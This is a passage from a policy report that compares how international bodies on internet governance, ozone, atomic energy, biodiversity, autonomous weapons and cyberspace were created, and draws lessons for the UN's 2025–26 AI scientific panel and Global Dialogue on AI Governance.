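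CSTD's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018) describes five meetings between September 2016 and January 2018, chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Benedicto Fonseca Filho. The members first asked what the main characteristics of enhanced cooperation were, eleven years after their leaders had agreed to it. They collected 37 written replies and discussed competing recommendations. At the last meeting, Fonseca asked for more debate on whether to create a new institutional mechanism, and the members amended his draft twice. They still disagreed about the nature, objectives and scope of enhanced cooperation, and gave up trying to agree on recommendations.

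According to Hill, a member of the 2016–18 group, both sides preferred failure to the available compromises. Defenders of existing arrangements did not want the report to mention new mechanisms, while advocates of change objected to leaving them out because this would imply that nobody needed them. The UN normally records both views when a group disagrees, but Hill says the defenders refused this.

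This undermines a basic assumption of the needs-first sequence, that states can discuss what is needed without committing themselves on who should do it. The members anticipated that accepting that existing bodies had failed to deal with spam would make it harder to oppose a new body for spam, so governments opposed to one had a reason to deny the failure. The debate over Major's "What?" had become a proxy for the debate over his "Who?". The same could easily happen with AI, since a government that rejects an international inspectorate has a reason to resist any finding that national oversight of frontier AI is inadequate.

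Failure to agree also affected the two sides unequally. Either side could walk away, but that left the existing arrangements in place, which only one side wanted.

Hill and the Internet Governance Project draw opposite lessons from these years. The Project thinks they show that governments have too little in common to make global internet policy, and that diplomats who hide hard choices behind vague words "just waste everyone's time". Hill replied, in a comment on its history, that the working group was not a traditional meeting of governments, and that companies and civil society were also divided among themselves. He blames the United States and its allies for refusing to compromise. He also calls them inconsistent for rejecting a new UN body while trying to take issues such as spam and data flows to the World Trade Organization, where outsiders cannot take part. Both are partisans in the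 dispute, but they agree about what happened, and neither thinks that another year of consultation would have changed the outcome.

Meanwhile, the original dispute was largely over. By early 2018 the United States had given up its oversight of ICANN and held only an ordinary seat on ICANN's governmental advisory committee. The Internet Governance Project considers that this removed most of the legitimate reasons for enhanced cooperation. Some governments still object that ICANN operates under American law. But the United States' decision to give up its power nearly resolved the working group's first priority of 2005, while the UN process meant to deal with it was making no progress.

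### The 2025 review

In December 2025 governments met in New York to review the summit's results after 20 years and adopted the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) by consensus. They reaffirmed the 2005 definition, keeping the phrase "in their respective roles". They also reaffirmed the Tunis provisions on enhanced cooperation and recalled the work of the 2016–18 group, but requested no further action on enhanced cooperation.

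They made the forum permanent. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* notes that it had previously worked under a temporary mandate, which governments renewed in 2010 and 2015. They also asked for several changes:

- The forum should report the results of its meetings to other UN bodies, which should take them into account.
- It should report every year on its efforts to bring in more participants and produce more substantial results.
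- It should set up a dialogue among governments, with other participants present.
- It should do more between its annual meetings and support national and regional forums.
- Its secretariat should be stronger, and the Secretary-General should propose a way to fund it sustainably.

The dialogue among governments is the most interesting of these. The forum's founders designed it for everyone to take part as equals, and left cooperation between governments to the other track. Now that that track has ended, a modest version of it has returned inside the forum. An existing body could take on a task that two working groups had failed to place anywhere, which supports the view that states find it easier to add a job to an institution than to found a new one. However, the new dialogue has no more power to make decisions than the rest of the forum.

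### How the forum scores

The forum does well on time to a working body, the first of this report's five tests. Governments agreed on a forum less than two years after asking for a working group, or about seven years after Tunisia's proposal. The forum scores close to zero on giving the other governments the share of power they wanted, because no intergovernmental body was ever created.

The forum has also lasted. It was renewed twice and then made permanent, while relations between the major powers grew much worse. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have grown up around it. Its weakness may have helped it survive, because governments that disliked its discussions had little to fear from them. Its funding is less certain. Governments promised it "appropriate staffing and resources" through the UN's budget, but in the same document they were still asking for a funding proposal.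 The IPCC's budget dispute shows how much can depend on funding.

The forum cannot order anyone to do anything, and its mandate made recommendations optional from the start. Supporters can fairly answer that its discussions influence decisions elsewhere, but this is hard to measure. When governments asked other UN bodies in 2025 to take the forum's results into account, they implied that those bodies had not been doing so enough.

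In one sense, participation is the forum's strongest point. Companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments, which gave developing countries a place to raise any issue. Even so, governments said in 2025 that these countries still needed help to participate effectively. The United States accepted the forum from the beginning, but that is probably weak evidence of its willingness to cooperate, since attending committed it to nothing.

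The most serious risks fell largely outside the forum's reach. It can discuss security and cybercrime, but governments have dealt with state behaviour in cyberspace through a separate UN process, and have now agreed on a permanent mechanism for it. Hill wrote in 2018 that spam and the digital divide were worse than in 2003 and that security and privacy had become key issues.

The 2025 document reports that 74% of people use the internet, up from just over 15% in 2005, but the share is 94% in high-income countries and 23% in low-income countries. Governments attributed the growth in investment to expanding markets and new technology. The summit aimed to close the divide, but it would be difficult to show how much it helped or hindered.

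### What practitioners told the AI dialogue

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, in the same week and venue as the annual WSIS Forum. Four days before the Dialogue opened, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) complained in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that many people in AI governance seemed unfamiliar with the internet's history, or uninterested in it.

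Defenders of the choices made in 2003–05 argue that the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) succeeded partly because governments did not pursue a global treaty or try to centralise rules for the internet. Governments created an open system that countries could adapt to their own needs, left technical standards with the bodies that already wrote them, and gave civil society and poorer countries a part in the discussion. A treaty from 2005 would have been drafted for an internet with around a billion users, before most of the services that people now argue about existed.

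This defence is persuasive for the internet because the internet already worked. ICANN and the standards bodies kept it running while the diplomats argued, so a forum without powers did users little harm. AI has many standards bodies too, but no established organisation tests frontier models for the whole world or can stop a dangerous one. If governments settle for a forum, the developers' own safety rules and whatever national laws exist will stay in place. People who think those are adequate can take comfort from the IGF, but for anyone worried about loss of control over AI, open discussion is a poor substitute for an organisation with those powers.

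Pielemeier and colleagues do not claim the forum was enough. They report persistent criticism that the process produced few tangible results, and they agree that governments have not effectively resolved its underlying problems. They also acknowledge that the process failed to hold anyone accountable or to govern an internet that has become highly commercial and contested.

Their advice to the AI dialogue was mostly practical. It should:

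- bring in people from marginalised communities and make the priorities of poorer countries part of its agenda;
- use the existing network of national and regional internet forums, and not build a new one from nothing;
- encourage people to take part in AI standards work, and resist any impulse to govern it;
- obtain ambitious commitments from governments and companies, and publicly track whether they keep them;
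- keep work going between the annual meetings.

Other internet governance veterans had said something similar a year earlier. Digital Watch's *Global consensus grows on inclusive and cooperative AI governance at IGF 2025* reports that Jovan Kurbalija, a member of the 2016–18 working group, and Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor of internet policy, wanted existing internet governance models to shape AI rules.

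The proposal to track commitments would fix the worst defect of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) without a treaty. It needs far less agreement than an inspectorate, but it does need someone with the money and standing to publish that a particular government or company has broken a commitment. Governments could have given the IGF that job in 2005, but they wrote instead that it should be "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding". An AI dialogue that also works by consensus would need approval for the same job from the governments and companies it would be reporting on.

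## Do other international bodies show the same pattern?

The climate panel and the Internet Governance Forum both suited the United States, which preferred discussion to a body with power over US policy. Both might have ended up weak whatever governments had agreed first. Five more cases help to separate the effect of the order of steps from the effect of states' interests.

| Subject | First formal call | Agreement on the need | Founding text | First work done | Powers | Key states |
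|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | April 1975, UNEP research programme | 1976 on research; 1985 on a general duty to act | Vienna Convention, March 1985; Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Limits on chemicals, 1989 | Binding cuts; trade limits on outsiders | All joined |
| Nuclear energy (IAEA) | December 1953, Eisenhower's speech | December 1954, General Assembly | Statute adopted October 1956, in force July 1957 | Technical aid, 1958; safeguards rules, 1961 | Inspections, mostly under later treaties | The US and the Soviet Union joined at the start |
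| Biodiversity (IPBES) | January 2005, Paris conference | June 2010, Busan meeting | April 2012 | First assessment, 2016 | Reports and advice | The US joined, then ordered its withdrawal in January 2026 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | None on new rules | None | None | None | The US and Russia take part but oppose a treaty mandate |
| Security in cyberspace | 1998, Russian resolution | Partial, from 2010 | July 2025 report | Contact directory, 2024; first plenary, July 2026 | Discussion | All take part |

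Governments took less than three years to go from the first call to a founding text for the IAEA, seven for the biodiversity panel, ten for the ozone convention and almost 27 for a permanent body on cyberspace. They have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without producing a founding text.

### How ozone states decided before they knew

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Industry disputed this for years. According to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*, the agency's governing council backed a research programme in 1975, and governments adopted a World Plan of Action a year later. Delegates accepted that there might be a problem without knowing its size. Estimates of the likely damage then changed sharply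 from year to year, which some people used to cast doubt on the whole hypothesis.

Governments did not wait for the estimates to settle. They built a way of deciding in stages:

1. Under the 1976 plan, scientists monitored ozone and studied the effects of its loss on health, and a coordinating committee reported regularly. The plan also covered ways of weighing the costs and benefits of controls.
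2. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, states promised to control harmful activities "should it be found" that these were damaging or likely to be. A government could sign without conceding that anyone had found it. The parties also created a conference that would meet regularly to review how the convention was working.
3. They had hoped to adopt a protocol on CFCs at the same meeting, but the drafters had not finished it. So they passed a resolution, printed in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), that sent the drafters back to work and asked for a workshop on what different controls would cost and achieve. It authorised a conference to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987".
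4. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, states agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to review the limits at least every four years.
5. The parties can tighten limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the result binds those who voted against it.

At first, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. An amendment published by UNEP later replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries. In practice, the parties have settled adjustments by consensus, but a lone objector knows the others could outvote it.

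The third step mattered most for speed because the resolution let negotiators start at once. They needed to start early because most signatories were in no hurry to ratify the convention, which came into force in September 1988, a year after states had signed the protocol meant to follow it. The resolution had nearly failed. The United States and its allies introduced it at the last moment, and European industry opposed it. Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped to pass it, and Tolba, UNEP's head, pressed hard for it.

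Other things also helped a great deal. In May 1985, weeks after the Vienna meeting, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the fear that followed. But states had set the target date for the conference before they knew about the hole, and scientists had not established its cause when governments signed in Montreal. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, stressed in testimony to the US Senate that states accepted substantial short-term costs to guard against "speculative future dangers".

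The costs of phasing out CFCs were also bearable. About a quarter of CFCs went into spray cans, which could use other propellants, and the United States had already banned most such uses in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, treats corporate power as an influence on how the ozone regime evolved. CFC makers could sell substitutes, but an AI company told to stop training a more capable model has no obvious replacement to sell, unless buyers will pay more for safer systems.

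### Two attempts to control the atom

Governments tried twice to build an international body for atomic energy. The first, less remembered attempt began in January 1946, when the UN General Assembly's first resolution created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The resolution asked the commission for proposals on sharing basic science, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons, and inspecting states to catch violations. This list of needs was admirably complete, and it would have covered the most serious risk.

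In the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the United States wanted international control and inspection in place, with no veto over punishments, before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban the bombs first. Each side's preferred order would have left it stronger during the transition, so the dispute over sequence was really about power. The commission was deadlocked by 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test, and the General Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

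President Eisenhower asked for far less in December 1953. He proposed an agency that would hold uranium contributed by governments and put it to peaceful use. The Soviet Union at first wanted states to renounce nuclear weapons before discussing any agency, but dropped that condition in 1954. That December the General Assembly endorsed the idea. A group that grew to twelve states drafted the statute, and 81 states adopted it in October 1956. The drafters reserved seats on the agency's board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, which gave those countries a reason to join and stay.

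The IAEA began with a proposal for a body, and its founders agreed quickly because they had put disarmament aside. Under its statute, inspectors could check only projects that the agency assisted or that states chose to submit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later required most states to open all their declared nuclear material to inspection, but the five nuclear powers it recognises still accept inspections only voluntarily. In 2026 the agency had 182 members.

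Starting with the easier task also had a drawback. The American programme that followed Eisenhower's speech supplied Israel and Pakistan with their first research reactors. Neither country used those reactors to make its bombs, but both gained trained people and experience years before any general system of inspection existed, and neither has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI body that began by sharing computing power and left safety rules for later would run a similar risk.

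### Biodiversity: a long consultation that nobody blocked

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is the closest example of the needs-first sequence working as intended. In January 2005 the French president, Jacques Chirac, called for a body like the IPCC to assess the loss of species. Scientists, officials and campaigners then spent almost three years consulting on whether the world needed one and what it should do. Governments took over at a meeting in Malaysia in November 2008. In June 2010 they agreed in Busan, South Korea, that they should create the platform, and they founded it in Panama City in April 2012. It published its first assessment, on pollinators, in 2016.

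The consultation changed the result. Chirac had asked for an assessment panel, but IPBES also helps countries build expertise, supports new research and develops tools for policymakers. Poorer countries, which have much of the world's biodiversity but fewer of its specialists, had good reason to want those extra functions.

It is harder to say what IPBES gained in speed or authority from the seven years. No major power was fighting to prevent the platform, and its founders had a well-known model to copy. They still took more than three years to get from their first intergovernmental meeting to the founding text, whereas the IPCC held its first session about 18 months after the World Meteorological Organization's congress called for such a body. No sudden event had given governments a deadline. IPBES can only report and advise, and its best-known finding, in 2019, was that about one million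 of the planet's eight million or so species face extinction. Broad participation at the start did not guarantee later support. The United States was a founding member, but the White House ordered its withdrawal in January 2026.

### Autonomous weapons: agreement that keeps shrinking

Autonomous weapons are systems that select and attack targets without a person intervening. In 2013 a UN human rights expert called for a pause in their development. That same year, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons, agreed to discuss them. The discussions have continued ever since, under a rule that decisions require consensus.

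They disagree mainly about whether new rules are needed. Russia argues that the existing laws of war already govern such weapons. Most participating governments reply that the drafters of those laws never had machines choosing targets in mind. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which found that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one by November 2026.

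The weeks before that month's review conference illustrate Underdal's law well. In early October, seven countries from several regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a mandate with 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, so the talks had broad political support.

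In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the United States wanted voluntary norms and Russia raised procedural objections. On 21 November the 128 parties gave their expert group two years to write "an instrument", and postponed deciding whether it would be binding until it was drafted. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, emphasised how little the diplomats could settle. The Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

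On paper, the decision puts substance before form, as needs-first advocates recommend. But the reluctant states accepted it because they can still veto the form later. The drafters will write the rules without knowing whether they will be binding, and a government that expects to defeat a binding text has little reason to compromise on the wording.

### Cyberspace: 27 years to a permanent meeting

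According to Tikk's *Cyber arms control and resilience*, Russia brought security in cyberspace to the UN in 1998 because it was wary of American doctrines of information warfare. The General Assembly adopted Russia's resolution without a vote and began collecting governments' views. A group of 15 government experts first met in 2004. They could not agree on whether to discuss the content of information or only the networks that carry it, and they finished without a report.

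UNODA's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019) reports that the next groups of experts reached consensus in 2010, agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace, and listed voluntary norms for state behavior in 2015. In 2017 a larger group again failed to reach consensus. The agreements of 2010 to 2015 did increase shared understanding, but they left states divided over whether existing law was enough, as they are on weapons.

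Cyberspace has had shocks, including the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals in Britain and computers around the world. The expert group's talks broke down the following month. In 2018 Russia and the United States sponsored rival resolutions, and the General Assembly passed both by majority vote. As a result, two groups worked on the same subject from 2019, one open to every member state and the other limited to 25 experts.

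A later open group ended in July 2025 with a consensus report that created a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) describes the concessions made to reach that consensus. By its account, the chair removed language on international law that states had accepted in earlier reports. A proposed group on international law was also dropped because European states and the United States feared it would become a place to promote a treaty. African governments had wanted the group and argued that discussing the law did not commit anyone to a particular outcome. Any state can still veto the participation of most outside organisations. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* gives a more favourable account of the final report, listing it among those that affirm that international law applies.

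Procedural disputes continued after the permanent body was founded. At its first meeting, in March 2026, Russia, Iran, China and others said member states should approve the leaders of its two working groups by consensus. The chair, El Salvador's ambassador Egriselda López, instead appointed them herself, pairing Australia with Egypt and Malaysia with the Netherlands. Some states were still objecting at the first full session in July, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, but the appointments stood. The working groups were due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December.

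The talks have produced one working tool, a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident. States launched it in May 2024, more than a year before they agreed on the permanent body. They could do this because the directory did not require them to agree about treaties.

### How much does the order explain?

The IAEA started as a proposal for an agency and took the least time, while the weapons and cyberspace talks started with the need and took the most. This pattern seems to favour founding early, but the slow talks also ran by consensus, which gave every state a veto, and included a great power that did not want the result. Either of these, rather than the order of steps, could explain the delay.

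Two attempts at international control of atomic energy give a fairer test of whether the order matters. The UN Atomic Energy Commission was created in 1946, within months of the first proposals, and its members were supposed to work out the details afterwards. This was close to an institution-first sequence, and it failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Eisenhower proposed seven years later, succeeded among the same powers because it offered both of them something and did not require either to disarm. The size of the task and the bargain between the great powers seem to explain the difference better than the order does.

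In 1996 the parties to the CCW failed to agree on a ban on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention, and they had a treaty in about 14 months. The campaign against cluster munitions took a similar route in 2007–08 and was nearly as fast. In both cases governments agreed on the need before they wrote the treaty, so a needs-first sequence can be quick when nobody has a veto. The drawback was lower participation, as the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia's army, which the treaty did not bind.

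The 2018 votes on cyberspace also show the effect of the decision rule. The General Assembly created two groups by majority vote in a single session, without agreement on what was needed. But it could not make the groups agree, and the permanent body had to wait for consensus in 2025.

The order seems to have mattered most for ozone. Governments took ten years to get from a research programme to a convention without specific limits, then agreed binding cuts in 30 months. The hole over Antarctica, the prospect of substitutes and American pressure all helped. But if states had waited for the convention to enter into force before reopening talks, those pressures would have had no negotiation to influence until late 1988. Governments could use the opportunity when it came because a group was already at work and a date was set.

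Great-power interests and the decision rule therefore probably explain more than the order of steps does. The order probably determines how quickly states can act once they are willing. Five cases are only weak evidence for this, because there are at least as many candidate causes as cases and the causes tend to occur together. A powerful state that wants a result will also tend to accept a rule that makes it easier to reach.

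### The failures that drop out of the comparison

People looking for models for AI governance usually start with organisations that exist, as the UN AI Advisory Body did. Talks that never produced an organisation, such as those in the UN Atomic Energy Commission that began in 1946, are easier to overlook, so they rarely appear in the comparison.

Studying only the bodies that lasted can make the less successful approach look better. Suppose states have tried 40 times to create a body. In 30 attempts they agreed on needs first, and six produced a body that lasted. In the other ten they founded a body first, and four lasted. Someone who studies only the ten survivors will find that six began with needs, and may conclude that this is the better route, even though it succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 40% for founding a body first. These numbers are invented, and the bias could just as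 easily run the other way, because bodies that states founded in haste and abandoned a few years later are also easy to forget.

The choice of starting date also matters. The IAEA opened less than four years after Eisenhower's 1953 speech, but more than eleven years after the General Assembly's first resolution, which is longer than IPBES took. Both starting dates are defensible, but people who favor founding institutions quickly are likely to count from 1953.

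Durable bodies also gain a reputation for foresight. UNEP now describes the Vienna Convention as an important precedent because states agreed to act before scientists had proved the danger. The convention must have looked much less impressive in 1985, when it made a general promise, its protocol was unfinished, and few governments were in a hurry to ratify it. Even during the negotiations of 1986–87, few observers expected strong controls. Its eventual success encouraged people to try the method on larger problems. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, a scholar named Najam recalls that this success raised the ambitions of those working on climate and biodiversity, where the costs were higher and there were fewer substitutes.

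The weapons decision of November 2026 resembles the ozone resolution of March 1985. In both, governments failed to agree on a protocol and gave a group about two years to keep drafting. If states adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2028, historians may well credit the Geneva compromise with making them possible. But the two cases differ in important ways. The United States pushed for the ozone protocol and opposed the weapons one, and the parties to the CCW will still need consensus when the draft is finished.

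## What has seeking agreement first produced for AI at the United Nations?

Separately from the Geneva weapons talks, governments at the United Nations have worked on non-military AI since 2023, and they have done much of what supporters of agreeing on needs first ask for. They took advice from experts, consulted widely, set up a panel to establish the facts and opened a forum to every country. By December 2026 this had produced a scientific report, a two-day meeting and a summary of the meeting, but governments had not yet agreed on which problems should come first.

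### From an advisory group to two bodies

When the Secretary-General formed the UN AI Advisory Body in October 2023, its members planned to agree on the functions AI governance needed before designing institutions. Their final report, in 2024, nevertheless recommended two specific bodies. One was a policy dialogue for all governments, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The other was a scientific panel, which Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, also traces to the Advisory Body. Governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that they adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future.

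| Date | Step | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Secretary-General forms the advisory body | Nothing among governments |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | That a panel and a dialogue would exist |
| August 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Their tasks, size and limits |
| February 2026 | Assembly appoints 40 experts | Who sits on the panel |
| 1 July 2026 | Panel's preliminary report | A first account of the evidence |
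| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | No negotiated text |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, New York | Still to come |
| September 2027 | Review of the Compact | Priorities and the future of both bodies, if governments agree |

The advisory group had estimated that a body to review AI regularly might take six to twelve months to set up. The first report came ten months after resolution 79/325, within that estimate, but 21 months after the Compact. Governments needed the eleven months between the Compact and the resolution to write terms of reference for bodies they had already agreed to create.

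Governments also picked the least demanding of the seven functions on the group's list. The panel reviews evidence, and the Dialogue may help make national rules compatible. In the resolution, governments did not assign anyone to collect incident reports, coordinate emergencies or enforce norms.

### What the two bodies may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out how the panel works. Its 40 members serve as individuals and assess existing research rather than doing their own. Each year they must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may add short briefs on particular themes. Their co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, may brief the Assembly up to twice a year. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation,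 and UN employees cannot serve.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society attend as well as governments. Its agenda has seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building, which means helping countries to acquire skills, computing power and competent institutions
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
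- making national approaches compatible
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Two co-chairs then write a summary. UN officials write in the *FAQ* that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum". They describe this as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing without the constraints of formal negotiation.

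Neither body may deal with military AI. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) shows that negotiators had written this limit into their drafts by July 2025. Governments also gave neither body the power to make rules, inspect laboratories, or require states or companies to hand over information. They asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources" and invited donors to pay for the rest.

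The resolution sets no end date for the panel or the Dialogue. The panel's members serve a three-year term, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Governments decided to convene the Dialogue annually, although they fixed venues only for 2026 and 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among AI policy specialists that the Brookings Institution hosted in July 2026. Participants contrasted a panel with a three-year remit and a Dialogue that could meet only once more, but the resolution supports neither description.

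They did add a clause under which the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of both bodies when it reviews the Compact. It is unclear what happens if the Assembly decides nothing. On the clause's plain wording, the meetings would continue and the panel would run out of members in February 2029. A government that wanted to close either body could argue that the clause would be pointless unless continuing required a decision. Under either reading, the Assembly can settle the matter by majority vote, so a single opponent could not end the panel by withholding consent. In the IPCC, by contrast, a single member can block the budget that way.

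### The vote on the members

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, though the United States could have asked for one. At the same meeting, the United States forced a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. So the American delegation was prepared to oppose a routine text alone, but did not request a vote on the AI bodies.

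Less than six months later, on 12 February 2026, the United States did object, asking for a recorded vote when the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay also voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Another 72 members did not vote.

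American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Several delegations regretted that there had been a vote. Under the Assembly's rules, the American objection made the panel's start awkward but did not delay it. The objection would have been enough to stop the panel under a consensus rule like the one in the weapons talks.

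A large majority of states will probably back a UN body that gathers evidence on AI, but we can infer little from this about how they would divide over anything that governs it. One text was adopted without a vote in August 2025, another passed 117 to 2 in February 2026, and the vote on the Russian draft that November was 79 to 57. The falling margins may not mean that support for UN action on AI is shrinking, because the three texts were different and Russia's sponsorship must have lost the last one votes.

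### What people asked for before Geneva

The co-chairs of the first Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, consulted for about six months and received 1,532 written submissions from governments, organisations and individuals. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue after July, which ITU highlighted as an area of consensus.

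The ranking is a poor guide to public opinion because people chose whether to write in, but it is a better guide to what governments will ask for when they negotiate. Most governments do not host a company that builds frontier models, and their more immediate problem is a lack of engineers and computing power. An agreement on needs that reflected governments' own ranking would therefore begin with training and infrastructure, and would cover inspection of the most capable systems later, if at all.

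The consultation closed on 30 April, two months before the panel published anything, so it recorded what governments wanted before they had a shared scientific assessment. Much of the case for agreeing on facts first depends on whether the assessment changes how governments rank their priorities, and the 2027 consultations will be the first chance to find out.

### What Geneva agreed on

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who stressed adoption and economic growth. The discussions covered four themes: opportunities, divides between countries, safety and compatible rules, and human rights.

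The co-chairs published their summary in September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
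- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These are the co-chairs' observations, and no government signed them. Of the four clusters, opportunities, divides and human rights each have their own point of convergence, but safety does not. The closest is the fourth point, which calls for "inclusive and interoperable approaches" and more coherence among existing initiatives in the longer wording printed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs did not list the panel's central warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, as a point of convergence. Delegates did discuss safety, and the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar,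 spoke afterwards of a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards, but the co-chairs evidently did not think the views were close enough to list.

In the same summary, the co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in NYU Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). So governments still disagreed about which problems to address, what functions were needed and what form institutions should take.

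More happened on the sidelines of the meeting, where nobody needed general consent. The Secretary-General announced a pledge on child safety and a network of centres for AI capacity-building, and pressed for a global fund. A Senegalese researcher who helps to run the network told the closing session that its centres had agreed on a cooperation framework within a few months. He said they were connecting existing centres, not creating another institution. The network's speed is not surprising, since it does what governments had ranked first, needs no treaty and threatens no one.

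UN agencies also counted their existing capacity-building initiatives. They found 623 across 66 parts of the UN system, of which only 87, about one in seven, involved more than one part, a UNESCO official reported in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the closing session. Two years earlier, in 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body had complained that the UN's own work on AI lacked coordination. A needs-first exercise ought to find this kind of gap, and the UN could narrow it without asking the United States or China for anything.

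Civil society groups were less satisfied. Five coalitions wrote the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), in which they complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice and that governments rarely engaged directly with participants outside government. They wanted the co-chairs to endorse a precautionary approach and to name uses of AI that states should ban, such as biometric mass surveillance. The four convergences include neither request. The coalitions still called the meeting an important start.

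### Who is supposed to say what is needed?

At the launch of the panel's report, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, answered that recommendations were not the panel's role, because policy advice would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence. The other co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, said that policy prescriptions would come the following week in Geneva, where states would take part. The United Nations has published a transcript of the briefing.

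But states could not prescribe anything in Geneva either, because the Dialogue does not negotiate. Tammsaar said in closing that the gap was now in "practical mechanisms" rather than principles. He repeated a challenge from the meeting to come to New York in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". He had hoped that Geneva would be AI's San Francisco moment, after the 1945 conference that drew up the UN Charter. Delegates in San Francisco had two months to argue over a draft charter, while those in Geneva had two days and no draft to work from.

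The job of agreeing on needs falls instead to the next co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, whom the president of the General Assembly appointed on 16 October 2026. Under the resolution, they must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Those understandings will go to the review of the Compact, which the NYU Center on International Cooperation expects in September 2027. The panel's first full report is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027.

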